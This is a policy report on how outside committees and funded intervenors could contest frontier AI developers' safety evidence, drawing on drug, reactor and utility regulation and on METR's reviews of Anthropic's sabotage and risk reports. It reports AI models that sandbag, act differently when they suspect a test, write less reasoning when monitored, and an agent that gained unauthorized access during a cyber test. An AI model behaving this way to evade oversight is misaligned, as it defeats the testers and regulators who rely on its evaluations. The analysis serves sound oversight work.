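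Suppose one application in ten has a serious flaw, and the staff catch 60 percent of the flaws. Out of 1,000 applications, 100 are flawed and the staff miss 40, or 4 percent of the total. An outsider who catches half of those 40 reduces the share of missed flaws to 2 percent of applications. An outsider who shares the staff's blind spots and catches only 8 of the 40 reduces it to 3.2 percent.

Suppose two equally skilled outside reviewers, each working alone, would find 50 of the 100 flaws in an applicant's safety evidence. The more useful one finds 30 that the regulator's staff also caught and 20 that they missed, while the other finds 42 that the staff caught and only eight that they missed. A regulator that chooses outside reviewers only for general ability may therefore pay mostly to have its own findings confirmed.

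The outsider will also raise false alarms. Suppose the staff would approve all 900 sound applications, and the outsider wrongly holds up 5 percent of them, or 45, at a cost of $10 million each. Every review costs $400,000, and the slight delay it causes costs the company and the public another $600,000. For 1,000 applications, the reviews and delays cost $1 billion and the false alarms $450 million, for a total of $1.45 billion. An outsider who catches 20 extra flaws is worth that much if the average missed flaw does more than $72.5 million of harm. If the outsider catches only eight, the harm has to exceed about $181 million.

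In general, the review is worth its price when

p(1 − s)d × L > C + (1 − p)f × D

Here p is the share of applications with a serious flaw, s the share of flaws that the staff catch, and d the share of the remaining flaws that the outsider catches. L is the average harm from a missed flaw. C is the cost of each review, including routine delay, f is the share of sound applications wrongly held up, and D is the cost of each such mistake.

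| Applications with a serious flaw | Share of missed flaws the outsider catches | Extra flaws caught per 1,000 applications | Harm per flaw at which the review breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Half | 60 | $22.5 million |
| 10% | Half | 20 | $72.5 million |
| 10% | A fifth | 8 | $181 million |
| 1% | Half | 2 | $748 million |

The flaw rate makes the biggest difference, which strengthens the case for sparing routine reactor license renewals an automatic review.

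The formula leaves out how the review changes other people's behavior. Companies may prepare better applications if they expect a hostile expert to read them. But staff who rely on the outsider may become less careful. If their catch rate fell from 60 to 20 percent, they would miss 80 of 100 flaws. The outsider would catch 40 of those, and the other 40 would get through, as many as staff missed before.

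Officials may also know about a flaw and approve the application anyway. *A Theory of NGO Activism* (Daubanes and Rochet, 2016) models a regulator that lobbying has persuaded to give extra weight to a company's profit. The regulator approves a harmful project once the extra weight reaches (harm − profit)/profit. If a project earns the company $100 million and does $120 million of harm to everyone else, an extra weight of 20 percent is enough. In this case, a challenger free of the same influence can help even without knowing more than the staff.

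But such a challenger can block a good project. Regulators had approved Shell's plan to dispose of the Brent Spar oil platform, but Greenpeace opposed it in 1995. Greenpeace estimated that the platform held 5,000 tons of oil, when the true figure was about 50. Shell gave in and chose another method, which turned out to be worse.

### What can go wrong

Greenpeace raised a false alarm because it had collected too few samples during an illegal occupation of the platform. The Ketek committee missed a flaw, backing a drug without knowing that one of the trial's sites was under criminal investigation. Poor access can cause both kinds of error, so a challenger needs to see the underlying data, including unfavorable results.

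Unequal budgets can stop the weaker side from searching at all. Gössl, Kusterer and Wambach (2019), in *Searching for evidence*, model a company that can afford to investigate three issues and an opponent with less to gain from winning. The opponent may see so little chance of success that it doesn't investigate any of them. Removing one issue from the case can lead the opponent to investigate, and the decision may improve even though the judge hears about fewer issues. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, likewise find that a neutral investigation can be better when private wealth limits what the parties spend. These results fit the reactor cases that Cohen studied, in which only well-funded intervenors won major concessions.

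Adding challengers does not reliably improve decisions. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when presenting evidence is expensive, each party may disclose less because others might disclose the evidence instead. This can leave the decision-maker worse off than with fewer parties. A regulator may therefore learn more by paying one group to examine the applicant's evidence thoroughly than by admitting five that can't afford to.

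A challenger may also want something other than a favorable decision. Opponents of a reactor can gain from delay if it makes the project too expensive to finish, and they can cause delay with arguments they expect to lose. However, Cohen found no clear sign that procedural complaints lengthened reactor cases.

Companies can also profit from doubt. Vaccari quotes a description of industry-funded research that "confuses the evidence and keeps the public in doubt". Doubt should hurt an applicant before approval, when it has to prove its case, but it helps the company once the product is on sale, because the regulator usually needs a reason to restrict the product. Gentzkow and Kamenica exclude this tactic from their model by assuming that nobody can obscure good evidence with useless messages.

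Finally, the decision-maker may ignore what it hears. Tirole concedes that it is a "strong assumption" that good information leads to the right decision. In the invented example, suppose the regulator acts on half of the outsider's objections, regardless of whether they are right. The break-even harm per flaw then rises from $72.5 million to $122.5 million. If the regulator instead rejects only the false alarms, the break-even harm falls to $50 million. Freedom to disagree is therefore valuable if the regulator can tell good objections from bad ones.

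That freedom can also discourage the advisers. *Motivating Agents to Acquire Information* (2017) models unpaid advisers who care about the outcome. The decision-maker gets the best work from them by making the decision unusually sensitive to what they find. The FDA did nearly the reverse when it approved aducanumab on grounds it had never put to its committee. Advisers who expect to be bypassed in this way have less reason to study a long briefing document closely.

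### Neutral committees and partisan intervenors

The case for advocates does not apply to advisory committees. Members of an FDA committee or the ACRS receive the same pay whatever the regulator decides. Unlike Tirole's investigator, they have no financial reason to avoid conflicting evidence, but they also have none to look for evidence that nobody has given them.

A committee is better suited to judging evidence and noticing what is missing. Milgrom and Roberts' skeptical regulator can draw conclusions from a missing test only if it knows that the company could have run one. Experts can tell the regulator this, as the ACRS did when it drew attention to the boron problem in NuScale's design, but only if they are free to choose their own questions. In Vaccari's model, their neutrality is most useful when the parties can slant the evidence.

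Intervenors have a stronger reason than advisory committees to search for flaws in an applicant's evidence. *Partisan Advocates* finds that experts who already favor one side cost less to hire than impartial ones. But intervenors will hide evidence that hurts their case, so a regulator that hears from them also needs someone who can check their work.

Committee members may share more of the staff's training and assumptions than an intervenor's experts do, but intervenors probably raise more false alarms. In the invented example, a committee that catches a fifth of the missed flaws and wrongly holds up 1 percent of sound applications breaks even at about $136 million of harm per flaw. An intervenor who catches half of the flaws and wrongly holds up 10 percent of sound applications breaks even at $95 million. If the intervenor's false alarm rate were 20 percent, its break-even point would rise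 to $140 million, and the committee would be a slightly better choice.

A regulator can also pair partisan reviewers, who look for flaws, with neutral reviewers, who check whether the flaws are real. In California's Edison wildfire case, a paid intervenor looked for flaws and the commission's safety staff checked them.

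## Who challenges AI developers' safety evidence today?

In the United States, the company that builds a frontier AI model also decides whether it is safe enough to release. As of December 2026, no federal law requires a government agency to approve the model first. Outsiders examine the companies' safety evidence, but mostly on terms the companies set, and a company can release a model before the outsiders finish.

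### What developers publish

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities, its safeguards and the results of safety tests. Some developers also publish longer assessments. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and has sections on outside testing and on models that recognize when they are being tested. OpenAI has begun to develop safety cases.

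Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is also close to a safety case. Its section on misalignment, meaning AI behavior that departs from what the developer intended, rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that severe misalignment the company has not noticed is very unlikely. This format helps critics because they can challenge one claim at a time. The company also included a review of the argument by its own AI model, Claude, which is not an independent reviewer. The blogger thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, could have requested an outside review but had not done so.

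### Who tests the evidence from outside

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body founded in 2023, has studied more than 30 frontier systems, some of them before release. It relies on developers for early access. Its work can be dangerous. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people, beyond anything their task called for. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and resumed most of its work around the start of October. Few outsiders can safely test an AI model's most dangerous abilities, whereas a residents' group needs no special facilities to read a reactor application.

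METR, a US nonprofit, evaluates models and reviews developers' arguments about risk. It worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally.

Outside auditors are due to become a third group of challengers. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by December 31. The deadline puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes this as a pledge to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators", and argues that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. The second condition is hard to meet if the company pays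 the auditor and can replace it. Both private firms that failed to alert the FDA about Ketek worked for its manufacturer.

The European Union has the only challenger on this list with a formal route to a regulator. Its AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts chosen by the European Commission. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Commission a reasoned alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. The Commission can then investigate. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission had been able since August 2 to evaluate such models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The panel doesn't need a developer's invitation to raise an alert, but an alert does not by itself stop a release.

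| | UK AISI | METR, at Anthropic | Auditors under the White House accord | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them? | The UK government runs the institute; developers grant early access | Anthropic | The company | The European Commission |
| Who pays them? | UK taxpayers | Donors; Anthropic supplies equipment and office space | The company that hires them | Public funds |
| What may they see? | What developers share, including some unreleased models | Since October 2026, nearly what Anthropic's own risk team sees | Unclear so far | Public information, plus what the Commission obtains for them |
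| What may they do? | Test models and publish findings | Test the company's argument and publish a review, subject to redactions | Audit; the scope is unclear so far | Advise the Commission and send it alerts |
| Must anyone answer them? | No | No | Unclear so far | The Commission may act on an alert but does not have to |

None of the four fully counts as contested review, because no US regulator decides whether a developer can release a model, and developers in Europe do not need the European Commission's approval to release one.

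### METR's review of a sabotage report

In February 2026 Anthropic published an argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to commit sabotage, which the company defined as "autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". Anthropic considered eight ways this could happen, such as a model deliberately doing poor safety research or corrupting the training data of later models. METR had reviewed a similar argument about older models the previous autumn, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

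For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the full text of the report, including five passages missing from the public version, shared a draft of its staff's own critique, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR added its own measurements of the length of software tasks the model could complete. Readers of the public version could not check whether the omissions were justified, but METR concluded that publishing the five passages would have had a downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although the company could have released part of one.

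Answers to the private questions changed some of METR's judgments. METR initially had a significant objection to Anthropic's evidence that the tasks used in training did not reward the model for seeking power. Anthropic then supplied more results from its automated scan of those tasks and disclosed that the scan had failed on 4 percent of them, which staff had given a basic check by hand. METR downgraded its objection to minor.

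Anthropic also admitted to METR that one of its experiments had methodological problems. The experiment measured whether the model could finish a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and it had probably overstated the model's skill. That made METR slightly less worried about this skill, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR rated each main claim on the quality of the reasoning and on whether it agreed. These were its verdicts on Anthropic's four general arguments:

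| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Did METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Its current training is relatively unlikely to give a model dangerous, consistent goals of its own | Significant issues | Mostly |
| Its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | Significant issues | Yes |

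METR rated 15 claims, counting both those about particular kinds of sabotage and the overall conclusions. It found significant problems with the reasoning behind eight, but agreed or mostly agreed with 14 and rejected none.

One of METR's two major objections was that Anthropic's alignment tests might miss bad behavior. The tests relied heavily on simulated situations, and Anthropic had not studied in depth whether the model recognized them as tests or how that affected its behavior. METR also knew of some minor misbehavior that the tests had missed, which suggested there might be more.

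METR also objected that Anthropic had not shown what Opus 4.6 was unable to do. Anthropic's main evidence was a small survey of its own employees, which METR doubted would reliably catch a dangerous new ability. METR wanted more predictions that a test could prove wrong, such as a list of long tasks that the model would fail to complete.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR (2026) said its confidence was based partly on the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations". A regulator deciding before release would not have had that evidence.

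METR and Anthropic also did not know about a serious incident that had already happened. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to another organization's system during a cybersecurity test. A contractor's test setup was meant to be a simulation but was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's first search for such incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three others but missed this one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found the missing transcripts in August while collecting records to give METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

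The January incident happened in a test, so it does not contradict what METR wrote about public use. But it shows that the absence of known incidents can be weak evidence. Anthropic found the gap in its own search because it had to prepare records for someone else, which suggests that outside review has a benefit not reflected in METR's verdicts.

### What Anthropic changed, and how the terms have shifted

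Anthropic sent METR a revised version of the sabotage report on March 3, 2026. METR reviewed that version separately and expected the public version to follow it, but recommended that readers start with its review of the original. METR's criticisms may also have influenced Anthropic's August Risk Report, which lists undetected test awareness among its limitations and examines at length whether models can act covertly. METR had raised both subjects, but Anthropic also had its own reasons to cover them.

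In the spring, METR was harsher about a different argument, Anthropic's claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion", METR wrote in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It held this view even in an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR could only publish its finding, whereas a licensing board that reached a similar one could refuse a reactor permit.

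METR's access has since improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the old terms. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it did not and made no redactions. METR made small changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept all its conclusions.

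On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reported that the team's six members had almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information. Three weeks later it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the details could help rival developers. METR had the right to disclose the removal, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The broader access gave METR a better basis for its judgment, but the public has to take more of that judgment on trust.

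METR used the same broad access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Such disagreement is useful because a threshold does little good if the company that set it also decides alone when a model has crossed it.

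Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too small, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company cannot take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

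The criticism of METR's authority is the strongest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but bank supervisors do not need the bank's permission to stay. The criticism of METR's independence is harder to assess. Its findings against Anthropic show that its staff are willing to embarrass the company, but nobody can tell what less friendly reviewers would have found with the same access.

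### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a drug in a trial, an AI model might behave better because it is being tested, since it can often detect signs of a test in the details of a task. This ability is called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only when it detects these signs, good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, reports on the institute's tests of unreleased models. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic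 had earlier reported about 29 percent for another model, Mythos Preview, but that figure came from different tests and can't be used to measure a trend.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of runs when it does not suspect a test, and never misbehaves when it does. If it suspected nothing, testers would see about 20 incidents in 1,000 runs. If it suspects a test in 960 of those runs, only the other 40 can reveal misbehavior, and there is a 45 percent chance (0.98^40) that testers will see no incidents in all 1,000 runs. This example is close to the worst case, because a model that considers the possibility of a test may dismiss it and behave as it would outside one.

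Testers can look for such suspicions in the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. This text can reveal things a reviewer would miss by seeing only what the model presents to the user. In an earlier study, UK AISI examined cases in which a model continued sabotage that had begun earlier in a simulated task. In 65 percent of Mythos Preview's cases, its reasoning did not match the harmless-looking version it presented to the user, compared with 5 to 8 percent for two other Claude models.

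But models increasingly reason well without writing much down. With no written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that AISI estimates would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. OpenAI has found that its agents write noticeably less of their reasoning when they know they are being monitored. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's December post, concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

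AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehavior that is hard to conceal or takes long reasoning to carry out. Some of its tests told models to leave certain things out of their reasoning, and AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. But developers' arguments already depend on monitoring. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI researchers call monitorability "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases and expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. An outside reviewer should therefore ask whether such a safety case holds today and how long it will remain valid.

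Independent testers face the same problem as developers, because a model can pick up signs of a test just as easily when an outsider runs it. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that regulators should keep testing models before release but rely more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorization. METR's reliance on weeks of public use supports that view. A single hearing before release, the usual practice for a drug or reactor, would therefore miss some of the most useful evidence.

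### What the bills in Congress would do

Congress has considered outside auditors since the summer of 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. On July 23 they introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

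Under the original draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, would license "independent verification organizations" to audit developers and look for critical safety incidents. If an auditor found a potential hazard, the developer would have to report it, and each violation could cost $1 million. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that NetChoice, an industry group, objected that the audits would put trade secrets and private records at risk. METR's redacted assessment shows that this conflict is real, but also that reviewers can see confidential material without publishing it.

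In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the organization Fathom, hopes for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are held accountable for real-world results. Competition could make audits cheaper and better. But if developers choose their auditors, it could also reward the most lenient ones, and the outcome would depend largely on how readily the government withdrew auditors' licenses.

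FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft's definition of an incident with those in California and New York laws. The federal definition was broader in that it did not require actual harm, but unlike the state laws, it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. An auditor working from the federal definition might have no duty to look for such deception, which is the behavior that worries AISI most.

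By December there were three major proposals, as Transformer reported that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who would examine a developer's evidence, and when:

- **The revised FRONTIER Act**, from Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards. An outside auditor could therefore find it hard to say that a model had failed, unless the regulator or the developer had set a standard to measure it against.
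- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. It is the closest of the three to drug and reactor licensing, with an applicant, a decision and a point at which outsiders could ask to be heard.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would see more than most outsiders could, but as the regulator's own staff they would be doing staff review. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

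The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would give people harmed by a model a stronger claim in court and could encourage companies to listen to critics sooner. But a lawsuit after an accident does not help someone who has found a flaw in a safety case and wants the regulator to consider it before release.

As reported, none of these provisions would give independent researchers or public interest groups a right to be heard before the regulator decides, or pay them to prepare a challenge. The licensed auditors in the original draft come closest, but their job would be to look for incidents, not to contest a developer's safety case.

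## How could committees and funded intervenors work in frontier AI approval?

Contested review requires a decision that outsiders can contest, and the MONITOR Act would create one by requiring approval before release. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the bill relies on independent verification organizations, rather than the government, to test models. A committee and funded intervenors could then examine the verifiers' work as well as the developer's.

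### Proposals since 2023

The fullest early proposal is *Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. It draws on interviews with 20 experts and a study of how the FDA regulates high-risk medical devices. The paper recommends that developers prove a general-purpose model safe to a regulator before releasing it widely. In uncertain cases, the regulator would consult a committee of independent experts, consumers, industry representatives and people the model might affect. Industry fees would fund the regulator and the outside evaluators it hired, and civil society groups would get controlled access to models. The paper wrongly states in one passage that the FDA's committees decide on approval, when they only advise.

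Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, were more doubtful. They defined approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's veto over what the company does next. They argued that it suits drugs because a drug is one identifiable molecule, researchers know most of the ways it might hurt people, and the regulator can follow the trials. It suits frontier models less well because other people can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, nobody has a complete list of the harms it might cause, and its developer can test it in private. They did not rule out approval, and thought that better tests and experience with other rules could improve the fit.

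The AI Now Institute (2024), a US policy research group, argued that FDA-style approval works best for particular applications of AI, where a regulator can check whether a product does its job safely. That is a good reason to review a medical chatbot separately from the model behind it. But a developer may use a powerful model in its own research before anyone builds an application, and a regulator that reviewed only applications would miss the risks of that use.

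*Certified Safe* (2024) adapted the US process for certifying aircraft. A developer would need permission to begin training a very large model. During training, the regulator would list what the developer had to prove before release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each item. Outsiders could comment on that list before the model was finished.

Later work has focused on auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for outside experts with "deep, secure access to non-public information" to check developers' safety claims. Developers' own policies often promise less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one policy under which the company's safety group "may opt to get independent expert opinion". In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups told Senate leaders that audits must be mandatory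 and independent.

None of these proposals would pay an outside group to contest an application, or require the regulator to rule on the group's objections, so most of the design below is inferred from the record of drug, nuclear and utility regulation.

### A trial run with Google DeepMind's safety case

One group of outsiders has already tried to take a developer's safety case apart. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. The argument has two premises:

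- To cause such harm, a model would need both a basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the reviewers disputed the first, citing two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the company over $460 million. Neither accident required stealth, because the faulty code already had access to an important system and the ordinary checks failed.

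The examples are imperfect because neither company was dealing with a saboteur, and Knight's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. But DeepMind had relied on the claim that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the reviewers found little evidence for it beyond an intuitive analogy.

On the second premise, the reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did poorly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the broader claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. They also wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the evidence did not justify deployment. In one, they noted that DeepMind had not ruled out that the model deliberately underperformed during testing.

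The reviewers could not establish which of Google's teams would use the model and with what tools, or whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when deciding to release it. DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the two sides had no further debate. Barrett and colleagues write that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it. A regulator should therefore check that a safety case is complete before sending it to outside experts.

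### Which models the committee should review

The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes that the regulator consult its committee when a case is uncertain. If the regulator decides which cases are uncertain, it can avoid the committee's criticism by judging a case to be certain. The FDA decides when to consult its committees, and they now review far fewer new drugs than they did in 2010.

Limiting review to novel features has a different weakness. A regulator that lists the novel topics at the start may leave out a problem like the one with boron in NuScale's reactor.

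A better rule would require the committee to review a developer's first application, any model with a dangerous new ability, and any safety case that relies on a new kind of argument. The committee would decide whether to review anything else. This adapts Bowen and colleagues' plan for the ACRS but makes more reviews compulsory, because AI regulators do not yet handle anything as familiar as a routine reactor license renewal.

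A government might also stop convening the committee. The best protection is a law that makes an approval invalid unless the committee has reported on the model or waived its review in writing. A developer waiting for approval would then want the government to keep the committee running. The law could also let the committee call its own meetings and members stay until someone replaces them.

This protection has limits. A president could leave seats empty and blame the committee for the backlog, and Congress could then repeal the requirement, as a pending House bill would do for the ACRS. A law cannot prevent this, and can at most ensure that abandoning the committee takes a public vote.

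### Finding members and keeping them

If the officials who want a model approved also appoint the committee, they can choose members who agree with them. An outside body such as the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine could instead nominate three candidates for each seat, and the regulator would choose one. Members would serve fixed terms. The regulator could dismiss them only for misconduct or a conflict of interest, and would have to publish its reasons.

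If 12 members served staggered four-year terms, three seats would open each year, and a new administration could not appoint a majority until its third year. Staggered terms help only if members can finish them. President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner without cause, and a legal limit on dismissals might not stop a president from dismissing committee members the same way.

Finding 12 people who understand frontier models and have no ties to their developers may be hard. Carpenter and Ezell note that US government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and AI has no comparable workforce. But much of the work does not require experience at an AI company. Barrett's team combined experts in safety engineering, machine learning, AI testing and governance. The team found serious gaps, even though some members had never worked on a safety case.

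The committee could reserve four seats for AI researchers and fill the others with people from fields such as reactor safety, computer security, biology and statistics. Members could not own shares in a developer or consult for one, and former employees would have to wait two years to join. More recent employees could answer the committee's questions but not vote.

These rules would not deal with friendships, or with members who hope for a later job at a developer. Some skills, such as getting a model to reveal an ability it does not normally show, may also exist almost entirely inside a few companies. There is no good solution to that shortage for now, but the committee can at least identify the judgments for which it had to rely on the developer's own experts.

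### Secret evidence and written answers

Safety evidence can help a competitor copy a model or a criminal misuse it. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers say when they withhold evidence, explain its role in their safety argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. A regulator could turn this recommendation into three levels of access.

| Level | What it covers | Who may see it |
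|---|---|---|
| Public | The safety case, summaries of the tests, and a note wherever the developer has left something out | Everyone |
| Protected | Full test results, training methods and details of the safeguards | The committee, the staff, and named lawyers and experts for the intervenors |
| Restricted | Material that would directly help someone build a weapon or break into a system | Committee members and laboratory staff with security clearance |

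The intervenors' experts would read protected files on a secure system that blocks copying, and would agree not to work for a rival developer for two years. The developer could object to a particular expert, or to a sentence in the expert's published findings, but an independent hearing officer would rule on the objection. When METR reviewed Anthropic's internal evidence, Anthropic made that decision itself.

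Every additional reader increases the risk of a leak, as developers will point out, and the danger is greatest for restricted material. An intervenor could avoid part of this risk by specifying a test for a government laboratory to run and receiving only the result. The laboratory would need tight controls of its own to avoid incidents like the one at the UK AI Security Institute. Under any procedural rule, the public would still have to trust a few cleared experts about the most dangerous evidence.

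The regulator should also have duties to the committee. To prevent another Ketek case, the regulator's staff should have to tell members about any known problems with the evidence, in a closed session if necessary. If the regulator wants to approve a model for a reason the committee has not considered, it should have to consult the committee first, which the FDA did not do with aducanumab. It should also answer each of the committee's findings before the approval takes effect, by accepting it, rejecting it with reasons or ordering more evidence. A reply like the NRC's, that it "acknowledges" the ACRS's view on NuScale, would not be enough.

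### Who may object, and how specifically

The NRC can decide who may challenge a reactor largely by how near they live to it. That test would not work for an AI model, because its effects are not tied to a place and almost anyone could say that it affects them. An AI regulator could not hold a useful hearing if it admitted everyone, so it would have to choose intervenors partly by what they could contribute.

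Some likely candidates signed the September letter to the Senate. Consumer Reports could speak for users, FAR.AI could contribute technical research, and Public Citizen already testifies before FDA committees. A selection panel outside the regulator could admit two or three groups per application, and everyone else could send written comments to the committee. Groups with the same objection would share an expert.

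Rival developers are better equipped than any nonprofit to test a model, but they would gain from delaying its release and from seeing its developer's secrets. They should be allowed to submit evidence but not to see protected files or receive funding.

Each contention should name a claim in the safety case, explain what is wrong or missing, and cite a test, a document or an expert's reasoning. Counter-cases like those of Barrett's team would be a suitable format. A group could argue, for example, that a developer tested a safeguard under different conditions from those its customers will use, but not simply that AI is too dangerous to release.

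AI regulators should not copy the NRC's rule that a contention cannot challenge the agency's general requirements. Licensing boards used that rule to reject objections about reactor accidents, yet the AEC later tightened its emergency cooling requirements for every plant. AI testing standards are even less settled. An intervenor who thinks a standard test is defective should be able to take the objection to the committee, which would have to answer it publicly. The application could continue in the meantime.

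Developers may fear that opponents will use the process to obstruct them. The regulator could probably prevent most of this by limiting each group to five contentions and accepting late ones only if they rely on new information. Groups would gain little from weak objections because they couldn't use them to prolong the case.

A strict deadline can also help a developer avoid scrutiny. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a proposed framework in which a government office would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block it. If the office missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on whether the office had enough staff to finish evaluations on time.

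Drug law once had a similar weakness. According to *Certified Safe*, a 1938 law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962 after the thalidomide disaster. If an AI regulator misses its deadline, the model should remain unreleased. The clock should stop while the regulator waits for an answer from the developer. If the regulator still hasn't decided after one 30-day extension, the developer could ask a court to order a decision.

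### Who would pay

Developers above a certain size could pay an annual levy to fund intervenors, whether or not they had applied for approval that year. Canada's nuclear industry similarly funds outside participation through its license fees. The panel that selects the intervenors could distribute the money, so the officials deciding an application would not control their critics' income.

The panel should pay for technical reviews in advance, whatever the reviewers find, and for useful legal work after the decision. Paying only after the decision, as California does, would not suit a three-month case, because a poor group would have to hire experts within days.

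Developers might still capture the process by funding friendly nonprofits, much as drugmakers fund some patient and consumer groups. The panel can require groups to disclose their donors and can exclude those that take money from the applicant or its competitors. It can do much less about experts who may go easy on a developer because they expect to work for it later, since banning all such moves would drive away many of the people the process needs. Having several challengers with different interests reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

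### A 90-day application

In this invented example, a company called Halden applies to release H4, a model that can work for two days without supervision and has access to customers' computer systems. Halden's safety case relies on a monitor, a second AI model that reads H4's written reasoning. Halden says the monitor stops 98 percent of harmful actions.

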